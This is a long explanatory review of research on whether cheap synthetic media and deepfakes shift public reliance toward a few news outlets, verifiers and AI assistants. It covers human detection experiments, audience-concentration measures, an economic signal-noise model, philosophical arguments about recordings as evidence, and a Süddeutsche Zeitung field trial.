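# Does synthetic media concentrate trust in a few institutions and AI systems, and is that bad?

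## What it would mean for trust to concentrate

Synthetic media are images, audio, video or text that AI has made or substantially altered. A deepfake is synthetic media that falsely depicts a real person or event. As synthetic media become cheaper to make and more convincing, people become less able to judge a recording by looking at it and have to judge it some other way. One prediction is that they will rely on a few news outlets, verification services and AI assistants, which would have a large influence on what the public accepts as fact.

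Suppose a reader sees a video of an airliner landing beside burning terminal buildings and cannot tell whether it is real. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing*, a review of image generators by Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), reports that fact-checkers debunked synthetic scenes of this kind, set at Beirut airport, in 2024. The reader can open a newspaper's website, ask a chatbot, look for a label on the video, text a cousin who lives in the city, see what a commentator she likes has said about it, or scroll on. Across a whole population, these small decisions determine who gets to vouch for recordings on everyone else's behalf.

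### What people can still tell by looking

A forger can now make a video from a prompt, without the editing skill or voice actor this once required. *The Generative AI Paradox* (Ferrara, 2026) calls this change a "cost collapse". In *DF26*, a benchmark by Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026), one freely downloadable model made a clip in about three minutes on a single data-centre chip. Still images are further along. Google's Nano Banana Pro accepts up to fourteen reference pictures and keeps up to five characters looking the same across outputs, so a forger can produce several photographs of an invented event that seem to confirm one another. A careful reader might look for a second photograph, but Wu and colleagues point out that such agreement is weak corroboration.

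Shykula and colleagues also tested people. They collected 271 real clips of a single person speaking to a camera, at a podium or in a studio, and made matching fakes with seven current video generators. An estimated 118 volunteers, mostly students at technical universities, then watched five seconds of each clip without sound and sorted the clips into real and fake. They caught 52.6 per cent of the AI clips and recognised 76.0 per cent of the real ones, an average of about 64 per cent. The paper's subtitle, "We Cannot Tell Fake From Real Anymore", overstates this result. Viewers who were only guessing would have called real and AI clips fake equally often, but these viewers called 53 per cent of the AI clips fake and 24 per cent of the real ones. The subtitle does fit one generator, LTX 2.3. When it started from a still frame of a real video, viewers caught 25.2 per cent of its fakes, which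 is roughly how often they called real clips fake.

Other experiments found similar accuracy. Xue, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Sure Enough to Share?*, showed 973 American adults videos of everyday scenes, half of them AI-generated, and measured 62.5 per cent accuracy at telling which were real. Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025), in *Synthetic Realities*, found 60 per cent accuracy among 87 viewers, who judged only 43 per cent of clips generated from text alone and 48 per cent of real nature footage correctly. Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026), in *Can You Trust What You See?*, tested 136 lay people on photographs like those submitted in consumer disputes (damaged parcels, spoiled food). They found 64.8 per cent accuracy overall, but no better than chance on images from the two strongest generators.

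The averages overstate how well people can detect fakes now, because they mix old and new generators. Das reports in *People spot AI-generated images from recent models 54% of the time*, a data note from the research group Epoch AI, that American adults spotted about 71 per cent of images from early Midjourney models and 54 per cent of those from models released since 2025. Laboratory conditions can also make fakes harder or easier to detect than they are in everyday life. Muted clips lack sound and context that might give a fake away, but the participants knew they were looking for fakes, while people scrolling through a feed usually aren't looking for them.

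People do not always notice that they cannot tell real media from synthetic media. In Verasight's November 2025 survey of 1,000 American adults, *AI-generated video detection inspires confidence in seven-in-ten Americans*, 71 per cent had at least some confidence that they could recognise AI-generated video. On average, participants in Xue and colleagues' study predicted their own scores almost exactly, but the worst-scoring quarter expected to get 59 per cent right and got 45, while the best-scoring quarter expected 64 and got 82. This matters for any prediction about where trust will go, because people who become worse at detection will look for help only if they realise that they need it.

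### Where concentration can happen

Epistemic centralization is a rise in the share of people's factual beliefs that depends on a small number of sources, verifiers or technical systems. *Position* (2026), a paper on AI as an extension of the mind, uses the term more narrowly, for the shift from search engines, which list many sources, to AI assistants, which give one blended answer. That shift is one of several routes to centralization.

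Centralization can occur among the sources people read: the newspapers, broadcasters and websites that tell them what happened. It can occur among verifiers, meaning the fact-checkers, detection companies and AI assistants that people consult about a claim they have already met. Hoq, Facciani and Weninger (2025), in *AI Credibility Signals Outrank Institutions and Engagement in Shaping News Perception*, ran an experiment with 1,000 people and found that AI-generated credibility scores moved their judgements of political news more than likes and shares did. That influence does not depend on the verifier being good at the job. Tan and colleagues gave their photographs to four leading AI models, which never mistook an authentic image for a fake but on average caught only 5.9 per cent of the pictures from the hardest generator. "Fake" from such a model is worth a great deal, and "looks real"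 is worth almost nothing. (An assistant that also searches for news reports of the event has more to go on than the image.)

Trust could concentrate least visibly in the technical systems that certify files. Some cameras and editing programs attach a signed record of a file's origin, and some AI companies hide a watermark in what their models produce. A few companies could end up deciding for nearly everyone which signatures count and who may read the watermarks. A valid record shows how a file was made, but not whether the event in it took place. *In Post-Authenticity AI Age, Knowledge Institutions Matter More than Ever* (Wihbey, 2025) argues that a certificate is meaningless to a public that distrusts the certifier.

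Trust can be concentrated in one of these places without being concentrated in the others. Suppose a country has forty independent newspapers that all send doubtful footage to the same detection company. Readers would seem to have many separate sources of news, but a single mistake by that company could appear in all forty papers the next morning.

### Reliance, trust and how to measure concentration

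Relying on a source means using it to form beliefs, while trusting it means believing it is dependable. The two usually occur together, but not always, so people's answers about whom they trust may not show whom they rely on.

Trust and reliance can move in opposite directions, so trust should be measured by what people report and reliance by what they do, such as visiting a site, subscribing or putting questions to an assistant. *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption*, by Campante, Durante and colleagues, describes a field experiment with the German newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* that raised some readers' concern about AI-made misinformation. Those readers' trust in news fell by a tenth of a standard deviation, and the fall included trust in the *Süddeutsche* itself. Yet their daily visits to the paper's digital content rose by 2.5 per cent soon afterwards, and five months later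 the paper had kept 1.1 per cent more of them as subscribers, which cut the rate of cancellation by about a third. A survey of trust alone would have missed this increase in reliance. Campante and colleagues favour the explanation that a source can become less trusted and still more valuable if everything around it has become worse.

For reliance there is a standard yardstick, which competition regulators use when they review mergers. Take each source's share of the audience, square it, and add up the squares. With four outlets holding 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent:

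0.40² + 0.30² + 0.20² + 0.10² = 0.16 + 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.30

The sum of the squared shares is the chance that two visits picked at random went to the same outlet. Its reciprocal, 1 ÷ 0.30, gives an "effective number" of about 3.3, meaning the market is as concentrated as one with 3.3 equal-sized sources. If doubt about online video then pushed the shares to 55, 25, 15 and 5 percent, the sum would rise to 0.39 and the effective number would fall to about 2.6, although all four outlets would still be publishing.

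A count of outlets can be a misleading measure of concentration. *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited* (Carragher, 2026) groups news sites by owner and expresses the concentration of their web traffic as an equivalent number of equal-sized owners. The United Kingdom has 215 identified owners and Türkiye has 26, but the British market is more concentrated because the BBC alone draws 40 per cent of the traffic. The British figure is about 5.3 equal owners, compared with 7.4 for Türkiye and a median of about 5.8 across the 42 countries with the best data. The ownership labels come from Wikipedia and Wikidata, and thin coverage can make a country look more concentrated than it is. Across countries, concentration had essentially no correlation with how far people trust the news, which is another reason to record the two separately.

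By the same measure, the news sites that five AI assistants cited were 1.23 to 2.08 times as concentrated as the sites people visit, depending on the assistant. Some of that gap may be unavoidable because an answer has room for only a few citations, and people don't necessarily read the sites an assistant cites.

However, shares don't measure how much people rely on news overall. If half the public gave up on news and the rest kept to two big papers, the index would show concentration even though total reliance on news had fallen sharply. Any test therefore needs to measure the total volume of reading and checking as well as shares.

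### Four predictions

The flight to trusted sources is the hypothesis that people who doubt content in general will make more use of outlets with a reputation for accuracy. In Campante and colleagues' economic version, a dependable source becomes more valuable as misinformation spreads. Hanania, a political commentator, argues that cheap deepfakes will add to the power and prestige of established institutions and discredit most of their challengers, while an impressionable minority keeps falling for fakes. If the hypothesis is right, people who have just learned how good fakes are should shift their reading and checking towards reputable outlets, compared with similar people who have not, and the effective number of sources should fall. The *Süddeutsche* result fits the predicted shift but does not establish that the effective number of sources falls, since one newspaper could gain while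 readers visit every outlet more.

Others expect general distrust. Ferrara worries that societies may "rationally discount digital evidence altogether". People would then disbelieve true recordings as readily as false ones, which would help anyone who wants to dismiss genuine footage. Some experimental evidence supports this. In *Seeing Is Not Believing*, a study of 100 people, those who first watched clearly labelled AI videos had more doubts about the genuine videos that followed. *Echoes of Doubt* (2025) reports that information about generative AI makes news less believable. If belief drops for an unknown account but holds up for a national broadcaster, people are discriminating between sources, which is the first step of a flight. General distrust requires a drop for both, and probably less use of news overall. A fall in belief averaged across all sources could therefore reflect either.

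Trust might instead scatter to friends, online creators and partisan voices. In Ferrara's account, persuaders could use AI to tailor messages to small groups, so that each group sees its own convincing "evidence" and a correction addressed to everyone reaches few of the people who need it. Scattering is easy to confuse with concentration, because each person's circle of sources may shrink while the population's grows. If ten equal groups each relied entirely on a different commentator, the effective number of sources would be one for each person and ten for the country. Evidence for scattering would be a rising effective number for the population, with trust shifting to personal contacts and to voices with no particular reputation for accuracy.

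Synthetic media may also change very little. *Deepfakes and Democracy*, a philosophical article, assumes that deepfakes have yet to affect elections significantly, and argues that they could do much more damage in a political culture where truth mattered more than it does now. Wihbey suspects that much of the online audience no longer cares whether a clip is authentic. People who do not care have no reason to look for a better judge, and neither do people who are sure they can spot a fake. The prediction of little change would gain support if shares, total use and trust all stayed level, both among people who see a lot of synthetic media and among those who see little. The studies would need to be large enough to detect a small shift, since a null result from a hundred participants is weak evidence either way.

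The four can be true of different people at once. Newspaper subscribers may come to trust their paper more while their neighbours turn to a podcast host, and a national average would then show little change.

### Whether it happens and whether it is bad

These observations would not settle whether concentration is bad. Wihbey wants platforms to subsidise journalism and give priority to verified sources, which would deliberately steer the public towards particular institutions. Carragher, looking at a similar tendency in AI citations, wants antitrust rules extended to the systems that produce it. They could agree on every traffic figure and still disagree about what to do, because the answer also depends on how often the favoured sources are right, whether they tend to be wrong about the same things at the same time, who controls them, and which newcomers they keep out. It depends on the alternative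 too. Relying on one good newspaper looks risky compared with relying on ten, but less risky compared with judging by eye, which gave the right answer about six times in ten in the experiments above.

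## Theories of how cheap fakes change whom people rely on

In an economic model by Campante and colleagues, it makes sense for *Süddeutsche Zeitung* readers to have visited their newspaper more even though they had come to trust it less. Philosophers have argued about what recordings give viewers, and what viewers would have to rely on instead if recordings stopped providing it.

### Noise, and who can keep it out

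In the model, a signal is an outlet's report of some fact, such as the number of people at a demonstration, and it equals the truth plus an error. The signal's variance is the average squared error, so an outlet with a small variance is usually close to the truth. Readers want accurate signals, so demand for an outlet falls as its variance rises.

In Campante and colleagues' model, generative AI adds variance to every outlet's reporting. Even good newspapers are exposed, because their editors may publish forged footage or hold back genuine footage they can't confirm. If every outlet took on all of the added variance, demand for the high-quality ones would fall. But a trustworthy outlet can limit its exposure to a fraction of that, for instance by paying staff to telephone witnesses. Campante and colleagues conclude that demand for an outlet grows with misinformation if the outlet is trustworthy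 enough.

As a simplified example, suppose two news outlets estimate the size of a crowd in thousands. The good outlet's errors have variance 1 and the ordinary outlet's have variance 2, so they are typically wrong by about 1,000 and 1,400 people respectively. A reader's best single estimate is an average of the two figures, with each weighted by 1 divided by its variance. This is the standard rule for combining sources whose errors are independent of one another. The weights are 1 and 0.5, so the good outlet's figure gets 1 ÷ 1.5, or 67 per cent, of the total weight.

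Cheap fakes then add 2 to the ordinary outlet's variance but only 0.5 to the good outlet's, because the good outlet checks its footage. The good outlet's share of her estimate rises to 73 per cent, although it has become less accurate.

| | Variance of good outlet | Variance of ordinary outlet | Good outlet's share of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before cheap fakes | 1 | 2 | 67% |
| Good outlet takes on a quarter of the noise | 1.5 | 4 | 73% |
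| Good outlet takes on all of the noise | 3 | 4 | 57% |

This reader should consider the good outlet less dependable than before, because its typical error has grown from 1,000 people to about 1,200. She relies on it more anyway, because the ordinary outlet's typical error has grown from 1,400 to 2,000. Her trust in the good outlet depends on its record, but how much she relies on it also depends on what else she could read.

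The point at which fakes start to help the good outlet is easy to derive. Write *g* for its starting variance and *o* for the ordinary outlet's. Its share goes up if the ratio of the ordinary outlet's variance to its own goes up:

(*o* + Δ) ÷ (*g* + αΔ) > *o* ÷ *g*

Multiplying out, cancelling the term *og* on both sides and dividing by Δ leaves

α < *g* ÷ *o*

Here *g* ÷ *o* is one half, so the good outlet gains share only if it keeps out more than half of the noise. Because Δ does not appear in this condition, the quantity of fakes affects how far the good outlet's share moves, but not whether it rises or falls. With α at a quarter, the share rises towards 80 per cent as fakes multiply but never exceeds it.

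The condition is harder to meet for outlets that start with a big lead. An outlet with a tenth of its rival's variance has to keep out more than nine-tenths of the noise to hold its share, because the same amount of noise increases a small variance by a larger proportion. An outlet with a long record of accuracy can therefore still lose share if its verification is weak.

The reader ends up worse informed, with the variance of her combined estimate rising from 0.67 to 1.09. But losing the good outlet would now reduce her accuracy more, leaving her with a variance of 4, compared with 2 before the fakes. The outlet's contribution to her accuracy, a rough guide to what a subscription is worth to her, has risen from 1.33 to 2.91. Even if the outlet took on all of the noise, its contribution would rise to 2.29, though its share of her estimate would shrink. In Campante and colleagues' model, demand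 falls in that case, so whether demand rises depends on how it is defined. A newspaper could therefore keep its subscribers as fakes spread, even while they gave its reports less weight relative to other sources.

### Investment, prices and market power

In the basic version, α is given. Campante and colleagues also consider outlets that choose α, at a cost that rises more and more steeply as they keep out more noise. Quality and trustworthiness are complements in this version, so outlets that were already good invest more in keeping noise out. More misinformation generally increases this investment. If outlets also set prices, the trustworthy ones can charge more and still sell more, while the less trustworthy have to charge less. More misinformation therefore gives an outlet that is trustworthy enough more market power, the ability to raise prices without losing most of its customers.

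In these extensions, trust can become concentrated without anyone planning it. One benefit is that the favoured outlets earn their position by checking more. *Social Connectedness and Information Markets* (Kranton and McAdams, 2024) presents a different model in which more misinformation can also raise the quality of information. Suppliers earn money according to how many people see their stories, and consumers want to share only good ones. In a highly connected population, poor stories travel widely anyway, so suppliers have little reason to invest in better ones. More misinformation seems to help by making people choosier about what they share, which gives suppliers more reason to invest in quality.

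Concentration will probably be modest if readers behave like the one in the example. With ten outlets, three good and seven ordinary, and the variances in the first two rows of the table, the effective number of sources falls from 8.9 to 7.9. A reader who averages sources sensibly still gives the weaker ones a little weight. Real subscribers pay for only one or two papers, so a small difference in accuracy could move a whole subscription.

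The example also assumes that the reader uses only news outlets. Suppose she has a third source that fakes do not affect, with a variance of 3, such as her own hunch about how big such crowds usually are or a friend who was there. Before the fakes, the good outlet supplies 55 per cent of her estimate, the ordinary one 27 and the third source 18. Afterwards the figures are 53, 20 and 27. The good outlet's share has risen relative to the ordinary one's but fallen slightly overall. If the third source is a hunch, this looks like general distrust. If it is a friend, it looks like trust dispersing to personal contacts. Anyone who measured only her use of news outlets would see a shift towards the more trusted one.

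Readers must also be able to tell which outlet screens out fakes. An outlet that spends heavily on verification gains nothing if its readers think every paper prints the same agency pictures. This gives outlets a reason to advertise how hard fakes are to spot, as the *Süddeutsche* did with its quiz, and to describe their own checking in flattering terms.

### Recordings as a check on what people say

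The model treats a video as one more noisy report. Rini (2020) argues in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop* that recordings also support testimony in a way that reports cannot support one another. Most of what anyone knows about public events comes from testimony, or what other people say. Accepting it is reasonable partly because speakers don't want to be known as liars or fools, and recordings strengthen that motive. Sometimes recordings correct false testimony after the event. Richard Nixon denied for months that he had known about the Watergate cover-up, but resigned within weeks of handing over a tape on which he ordered the CIA to interfere with the FBI's inquiry. More often, Rini thinks, people describe public events more carefully in the first place because they know that somebody may have filmed them. She calls this support for testimony an "epistemic backstop".

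Rini worries more that people will stop believing genuine recordings than that they will believe fake ones. After a few public disputes over whether a damning tape is real, nobody would expect a tape to settle anything. She draws on the idea from the philosophy of photography that looking at a photograph is close to seeing the thing itself, whereas a painting is a kind of testimony, because the viewer depends on the painter's skill and honesty. In Berlin, she saw Leo von Klenze's painting of a temple at Agrigento, which she had visited, and felt that something was wrong with it. A photograph later showed her that the view was impossible. If deepfakes turn recordings into testimony too, a video will be only as reliable as its maker's reputation. Axios' *Philosophers tackle deepfakes* (2019) had already reported her worry that the public would have only the messenger's reputation to rely on.

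If recordings could no longer back up testimony, people would rely more on individuals and organisations with an established reputation than on bystanders with phones. Rini notes that video has sometimes let members of marginalised groups confront a public that did not believe them, as with smartphone footage of police brutality against Black Americans. Such witnesses would then need somebody with standing to vouch for their footage. Rini describes how people learned about public events from eyewitnesses and newspapers before recordings existed, but she doubts that the norms of that time would work in a world of instant global communication.

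She also gives reasons to think trust could scatter instead of concentrating in newspapers. She expects opinion about a disputed recording to split along party lines, with each side believing the politician it likes. Once channels fill with obvious rubbish, she argues, people give up assessing information and believe whatever suits their worldview. She does not develop a further difficulty, which is that the fear of being caught on tape has also kept institutions honest. If a ministry or a broadcaster knows that no recording can prove it wrong, it has less reason to be careful, so people could come to rely on institutions more just as institutions became less reliable.

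An obvious objection is that people have altered photographs for over a century without any such collapse. Rini's most important reply is that people could check photographs against video. When a strange photograph of Joe Biden appearing to nibble his wife's finger circulated in 2019, a journalist looked for video of the same moment. Rini thought in 2019 that 3D video might one day provide a similar check on ordinary video, but she was not sure that anything would. She also points out that people could quickly find video when someone disputed a claim. In 2016 a reporter accused Corey Lewandowski, Donald Trump's campaign manager, of grabbing her arm, and the campaign replied that no camera had caught it. Reporters then found two videos from different angles, which were convincing because nobody believed that a newsroom could fake them overnight.

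That part of the argument has held up well. Generators now work in minutes, so the idea of an overnight fake is no longer absurd, although two consistent views of one scuffle are harder to make than a single clip. Rini's 2020 paper was explicitly a forecast, and whether people have in fact stopped accepting genuine recordings is a separate question.

### How much a video tells a viewer

In *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes* (2020), Don Fallis argues, more modestly, that deepfakes reduce the amount of information that videos carry, which is easier to quantify. He uses the philosopher Brian Skyrms's account of information, on which a signal carries information about an event to the extent that it changes the event's probability.

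Suppose, again with made-up figures, that a viewer thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that her mayor takes bribes. If he does, there is a 50 per cent chance that a video of it surfaces. If he doesn't, there used to be a 1 per cent chance that somebody would circulate a convincing fake. Under those odds, a video should raise her estimate to 93 per cent. If cheap fakes increase the 1 per cent to 10, the same video should raise her estimate only to 56 per cent. Skyrms measures information as the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the new probability to the old, so the information in the video falls from 2.2 bits to 1.5.

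The viewer in this example loses out without being deceived, because the viewer correctly recognises that the video might be fake, though it may well be genuine. Kirkpatrick (2026), in *Deepfakes at Face Value*, summarises the point by saying that deepfakes both give people false beliefs and deprive them of true ones. Harris (2022), in *Real Fakes*, starts from the conditions for knowledge, which philosophers usually take to include truth, belief and some kind of warrant, meaning good grounds. Fakes can interfere with any of these, and Harris pays most attention to warrant. On that view, a person could believe a genuine clip and still not know that the event happened, because she would have believed a fake in her feed just as readily.

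If the bribery video comes from a newspaper whose editors still let a fake through only 1 per cent of the time, the viewer's confidence returns to 93 per cent. She needs a low rate of false alarms, and a careful source can provide that even when video as a whole has become less reliable. This gives viewers another reason to turn to trusted sources.

Two unknown accounts would do nearly as well, provided they were independent. If each had a 10 per cent false-alarm rate, two separate videos of the bribe would raise her confidence to 86 per cent, and a third would raise it to 97. But one forger can run three accounts, and then the second and third videos add nothing. It is hard to know whether the videos come from different people. Checking is slow, and newsrooms and verification companies are better placed to do it than a viewer is. So the theory allows ordinary people to replace institutions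 as a source of footage, but viewers would still depend on somebody to check that the footage has several origins.

### Practices and the people who enforce them

Habgood-Coote (2023), in *Deepfakes and the epistemic apocalypse*, thinks that Rini misdescribes the starting point, because viewers never depended on the camera alone. He draws on the philosopher Sanford Goldberg, who holds that people reading an instrument such as a thermometer rely on no particular person but on a whole practice of designing, running and maintaining thermometers properly. In the same way, a video is only as reliable as the norms that govern filming, editing and publishing, and people were breaking those norms long before deepfakes, with misleading cuts, false captions and footage played at the wrong speed. Habgood-Coote thinks deepfakes make this problem worse by degree, and contrasts this with Rini's view that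 videos will become a different kind of evidence. He places Fallis among those who describe a change of degree.

Habgood-Coote supports the claim with history. In 1871 the portrait photographer Eugène Appert combined empty streets, posed actors and pasted-on heads into pictures of atrocities by the Paris Commune, which he sold as photographs. Newspaper printers in Europe and the United States routinely touched up pictures by hand, and in 1898 the editor of a photography magazine wrote that everybody "fakes". The practice became rare in news mainly because newspaper photographers built a professional identity around truthfulness, and "faker" became an insult. Habgood-Coote argues that anyone who believes deepfakes make knowledge from recordings impossible should also believe it was impossible for much of the history of photography.

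He also doubts that testimony needs a different kind of evidence to keep it reliable. People might do that by checking sources against one another, in which case it would not be a disaster if videos became just another kind of testimony. But cross-checking works only while there are several sources that do not copy one another, so people have less to check against as trust concentrates in a few dominant ones.

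Habgood-Coote criticises proposals to shore up established newspapers, broadcasters and fact-checkers. He does not think such support is bad in itself, but he argues that the proposals assume that these organisations worked well in the past and draw attention away from what is wrong with them. He would also like communities to enforce norms, and gives the example of #YourSlipIsShowing, a hashtag that Shafiqah Hudson and I'Nasah Crockett set up in 2014 to expose Twitter accounts whose owners pretended to be Black.

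Habgood-Coote's historical example, however, suggests the less welcome conclusion that if enforced norms make recordings believable, trust will concentrate where someone can enforce them, mostly among employers, professional bodies and platforms. Newspaper photographers made their pictures credible by separating themselves from people who faked. This worked because colleagues could call out a photographer who cheated, and the photographer had a career to lose. Habgood-Coote quotes the philosopher Dominic Lopes, who says people still trust photographs in fields such as news because manipulation there "is unprofessional, and is punished". An anonymous account has no job to lose. Hashtag campaigns may be able to police communities whose members know one another's manners, but a clip from a war zone has no such community around it.

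In 2023 Habgood-Coote described most deepfakes as "superbly janky" and pointed to a 2022 fake of Volodymyr Zelensky whose head sat off-centre on his neck. That description is now dated. Viewers in Shykula and colleagues' experiment missed nearly half of the AI clips they saw. This weakens his suggestion that the technology was overrated, but his account of norms does not depend on fakes being crude.

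### Whether enough people want fakes for the supply to matter

The theories so far all assume that more fakes will mean more doubt or more error. The misinformation researchers Simon, Altay and Mercier disputed this in *Misinformation Reloaded?* (2023). They argued that false stories were already abundant and cheap to produce, yet most people saw few of them because they got their news from mainstream outlets. A small minority, often people with strong partisan views or little trust in institutions, consumed most of the misinformation and already had as much as they wanted, so extra supply would mostly go unread. The researchers also expected better-made fakes to change little, since existing misinformation did not depend on being well made. Sorell had similarly argued in *Deepfakes and political misinformation in US elections* (2022) that the believability of visual misinformation does not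 necessarily depend on its technical quality.

Faking video has become much cheaper since then, which tests the argument's claim about supply more severely than anything available in 2023. Its claim about exposure still has supporters. *Echoes of Doubt* cites earlier work by Acerbi, Altay and Mercier, which found that people encounter misinformation online less often than is commonly assumed. The article adds that public concern is nevertheless relatively high, and that generative AI may increase it.

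In the signal-noise model, the limited-demand argument amounts to assuming that Δ is small. Suppose fakes add only 0.1 to the ordinary outlet's variance and a quarter of that to the good one's. The good outlet's share then rises from 66.7 to 67.2 per cent, a change too small for any survey to detect. The condition for the share to rise is the same as before, but the model now predicts little change.

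However, a reader chooses between outlets based on how much noise she believes there is. The *Süddeutsche* quiz showed people no fakes beyond the few pictures in it, yet it raised both concern and visits. Worry about misinformation can therefore change the demand for news even when demand for misinformation stays flat. A reader who overreacts in this way loses little accuracy. If she believes that fakes have added 2 to the ordinary outlet's variance when they have added 0.1, she gives the good outlet 73 per cent of the weight when 67 would be best, and the variance of her estimate is 0.70 instead of 0.69. Exaggerated fear probably does more harm to the sources she drops altogether, including honest ones that are unfamiliar to her.

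The argument also concerns people who look for falsehoods that suit their views, and not everyone who sees a fake is doing that. Someone watching a clip of an airliner beside burning buildings at Beirut airport wants to know whether the airport is on fire. In the first hours there may be little real footage, and a fake meets the same demand a real recording would. The case that demand for fakes is limited is therefore stronger for partisan stories than for breaking news, and stronger for what people read than for what they need someone to check.

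For the minority that Simon, Altay and Mercier describe, the model can predict a shift away from established outlets. Suppose a woman considers the national broadcaster unreliable, with a variance of 5, and her favourite commentator sound, with a variance of 1. By the condition derived above, more fakes will increase the commentator's share as long as she believes he keeps out more than four-fifths of the noise, whether or not he does. Campante and colleagues plan to study the interaction between partisanship and AI-made misinformation next.

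## Experiments on doubt, labels and demand for news

Doubt about online content could send readers to a careful newspaper, to a favourite commentator or away from news altogether. Researchers can test this by raising doubt in a randomly chosen group and comparing its behaviour with that of the other participants. Most have measured only what people believe afterwards, but Campante and colleagues also recorded what people read and whether they kept paying for news.

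*Deepfakes and Disinformation* (Vaccari and Chadwick, 2020) reports an early experiment that predates today's generators. About 2,000 British adults saw versions of a 2018 deepfake, voiced by the comedian Jordan Peele, in which Barack Obama appears to insult Donald Trump. Viewers were more likely to be left uncertain than deceived, and the uncertain ones trusted news on social media less. The study did not track where those people went for news afterwards.

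### The *Süddeutsche Zeitung* trial

Between 25 February and 9 March 2025 the *Süddeutsche*, Germany's largest non-tabloid daily, emailed its subscribers and showed a pop-up to 1 per cent of its website visitors, inviting them to take a short quiz. Of the 17,199 people who took it, 16,195 (94 per cent) were already subscribers. About 6,000 could be matched to records of their reading and subscriptions.

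Campante and colleagues randomly gave each person either an AI quiz or a geography quiz. In the AI quiz, people saw three pairs of pictures, each with one real photograph and one AI-generated picture, and had to say whether the left, right, both or neither was generated. In the geography quiz, people saw the same pairs, but with the original photograph that Campante and colleagues had altered in place of each fake, and had to say in which countries the pictures were taken. Each quiz took about four minutes. People got 88 per cent of the geography questions right and 28 per cent of the AI questions, where random guessing would have scored 25 per cent. About 200 of some 8,500 people got all three AI questions right, and more than a third got none.

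The AI quiz raised concern about misinformation by 0.31 standard deviations. That was only 0.22 points on a scale from 0 to 6, because the average answer was already about 5.6.

Trust fell slightly for all six of the outlets and platforms in the survey. Campante and colleagues report a fall of 0.1 standard deviations in the abstract of their 2025 working paper and 0.05 in slides from July 2026. Both figures are probably right. Trust in each outlet fell by between 0.04 and 0.07 standard deviations, while an index that averages all six fell by about 0.09. Averaging cancels out some of the differences between people, so the index has a smaller standard deviation and the same fall is larger relative to it. Trust in the *Süddeutsche*, for example, dropped by 0.02 points from an average of 2.9 out of 3.

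In the first three days after the quiz, visits were 2.5 per cent higher in the AI group than in the geography group, or about one extra visit per reader every nine days. The effect shrank steadily over the next three weeks, and after the fifth day it was too small to distinguish from zero.

The effect on cancellations grew while the extra visits disappeared. After two months the AI group had kept 0.4 percentage points more of its subscribers, which could be chance. After five months the gap was 1.2 points. Only about 3.5 per cent of subscribers had cancelled by then, so this was a cut of about a third. With some 3,100 subscribers in each group, the gap amounts to roughly 37 fewer cancellations, so the margin of error is wide, and the true reduction could be less than a tenth or more than half. One possible reason for the delay is that subscribers rarely think about cancelling, so a change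 of mind in March may only matter when a renewal notice arrives in June.

Campante and colleagues checked several more mundane explanations for the extra visits. The visits were not to the survey pages and did not come through social media. Readers read more about politics and economics but not about sport or AI, and the increase came mainly from people who had previously shown less interest in politics. A hard quiz does not seem to drive people to the website by itself, since people who found the geography quiz hard behaved much like those who found it easy.

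Heavy readers, about a quarter of those tracked, accounted for roughly three-quarters of the increase. They averaged 11.5 visits a day and added about a quarter of a visit. Light readers averaged one visit every three days and added nothing, although the quiz worried them just as much. Campante had listed this comparison in the trial's advance registration, *AI Misinformation and Trust in News* (2025), without predicting which group would respond more. Doubt strengthened an existing habit, which is awkward for the theory of a flight to trusted sources, since light readers have the most room to rely more on the paper.

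Readers who found the AI quiz hard also responded more than those who found it easy. Price (2025), in *AI increases misinformation–and the value of trusted news*, an article for the publishers' trade association Digital Content Next, concluded that people rely more on reliable sources once they recognise how hard misinformation is to navigate. This may be right, but Campante and colleagues warn that they did not assign difficulty at random, and people who struggle with the quiz may differ from others in many ways. Price also reports that readers who found the quiz hard became willing to pay 3.5 per cent more for a subscription. Across everyone who took the quiz, willingness to pay did not change.

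The trial does not show whether trust became more concentrated. Nearly all participants already paid for the *Süddeutsche*, a respected newspaper that broke the Panama Papers story. Campante and colleagues did not record what else participants read, so the effective number of sources may not have fallen. The newspaper also gave readers the quiz. Readers may have concluded that online pictures are unreliable, or that the *Süddeutsche* is good at spotting fakes, and the second conclusion would not help a newspaper that had said nothing on the subject. Felix Hagemeister, one of the four researchers, works for the *Süddeutsche*, which stood to gain an estimated €456,000 a year from the subscribers it kept.

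The worry may not last either. Campante and colleagues surveyed a different sample of 1,683 people in February 2026 and found no effect of the quiz on concern or on trust in any outlet. Trust in the *Süddeutsche* had even less room to rise in that sample, where it averaged 2.997 out of 3.

A second trial should be more precise. In *Information Interventions about Deepfakes and their Impact on News Consumption* (2025), Campante and colleagues registered a plan to test about 100,000 of the newspaper's subscribers, then raised the number to about 150,000. A third received an email linking to an article and quiz that teach readers to spot deepfake videos. Another third received an email linking to an ordinary article, and the rest received no email. Comparing the two emailed groups separates the effect of the deepfake lesson from the effect of hearing from the newspaper. With 50,000 people in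 each group, the margin of error on cancellations would be about a quarter of the first trial's, although many subscribers will not have opened the email. The emails went out in late September 2025, and the registry now lists the trial as completed but includes no results.

### Doubt about an outlet's own pictures

The *Süddeutsche* quiz made people doubt pictures in general. Readers can also doubt a picture published by the outlet they are reading, and in an experiment by Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025), *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, this doubt was associated with lower demand for news.

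Adena and colleagues gave 2,870 British adults the same real article about protests in California from The Conversation, a website where academics write for general readers. Some people saw it with the original news agency photograph, with or without the photographer's credit. Others saw it with a close AI-generated copy of the photograph, with or without a label saying that AI had made it. Everyone could then ask for the outlet's free weekly newsletter.

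Demand for the newsletter barely differed between the four groups. It appealed to 36.5 per cent of those who saw the uncredited photograph, 39.3 per cent who saw it with a credit, 37.0 per cent who saw the unlabelled AI copy and 37.2 per cent who saw the labelled one. The sample was large enough to rule out average effects of more than about 5.5 to 8 percentage points, but not smaller ones.

Adena and colleagues then asked whether the picture was AI-generated, and the answers barely depended on whether it was. Among people who had seen the real photograph without a credit, 47.2 per cent said it was AI-generated, compared with 45.8 per cent of those who had seen the unlabelled AI copy. Crediting the photographer lowered the figure for the real photograph only to 42.9 per cent. Labelling the copy as AI-generated raised its figure only to 51.6 per cent, so nearly half of the people who had just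 seen the label said the picture was not AI-generated.

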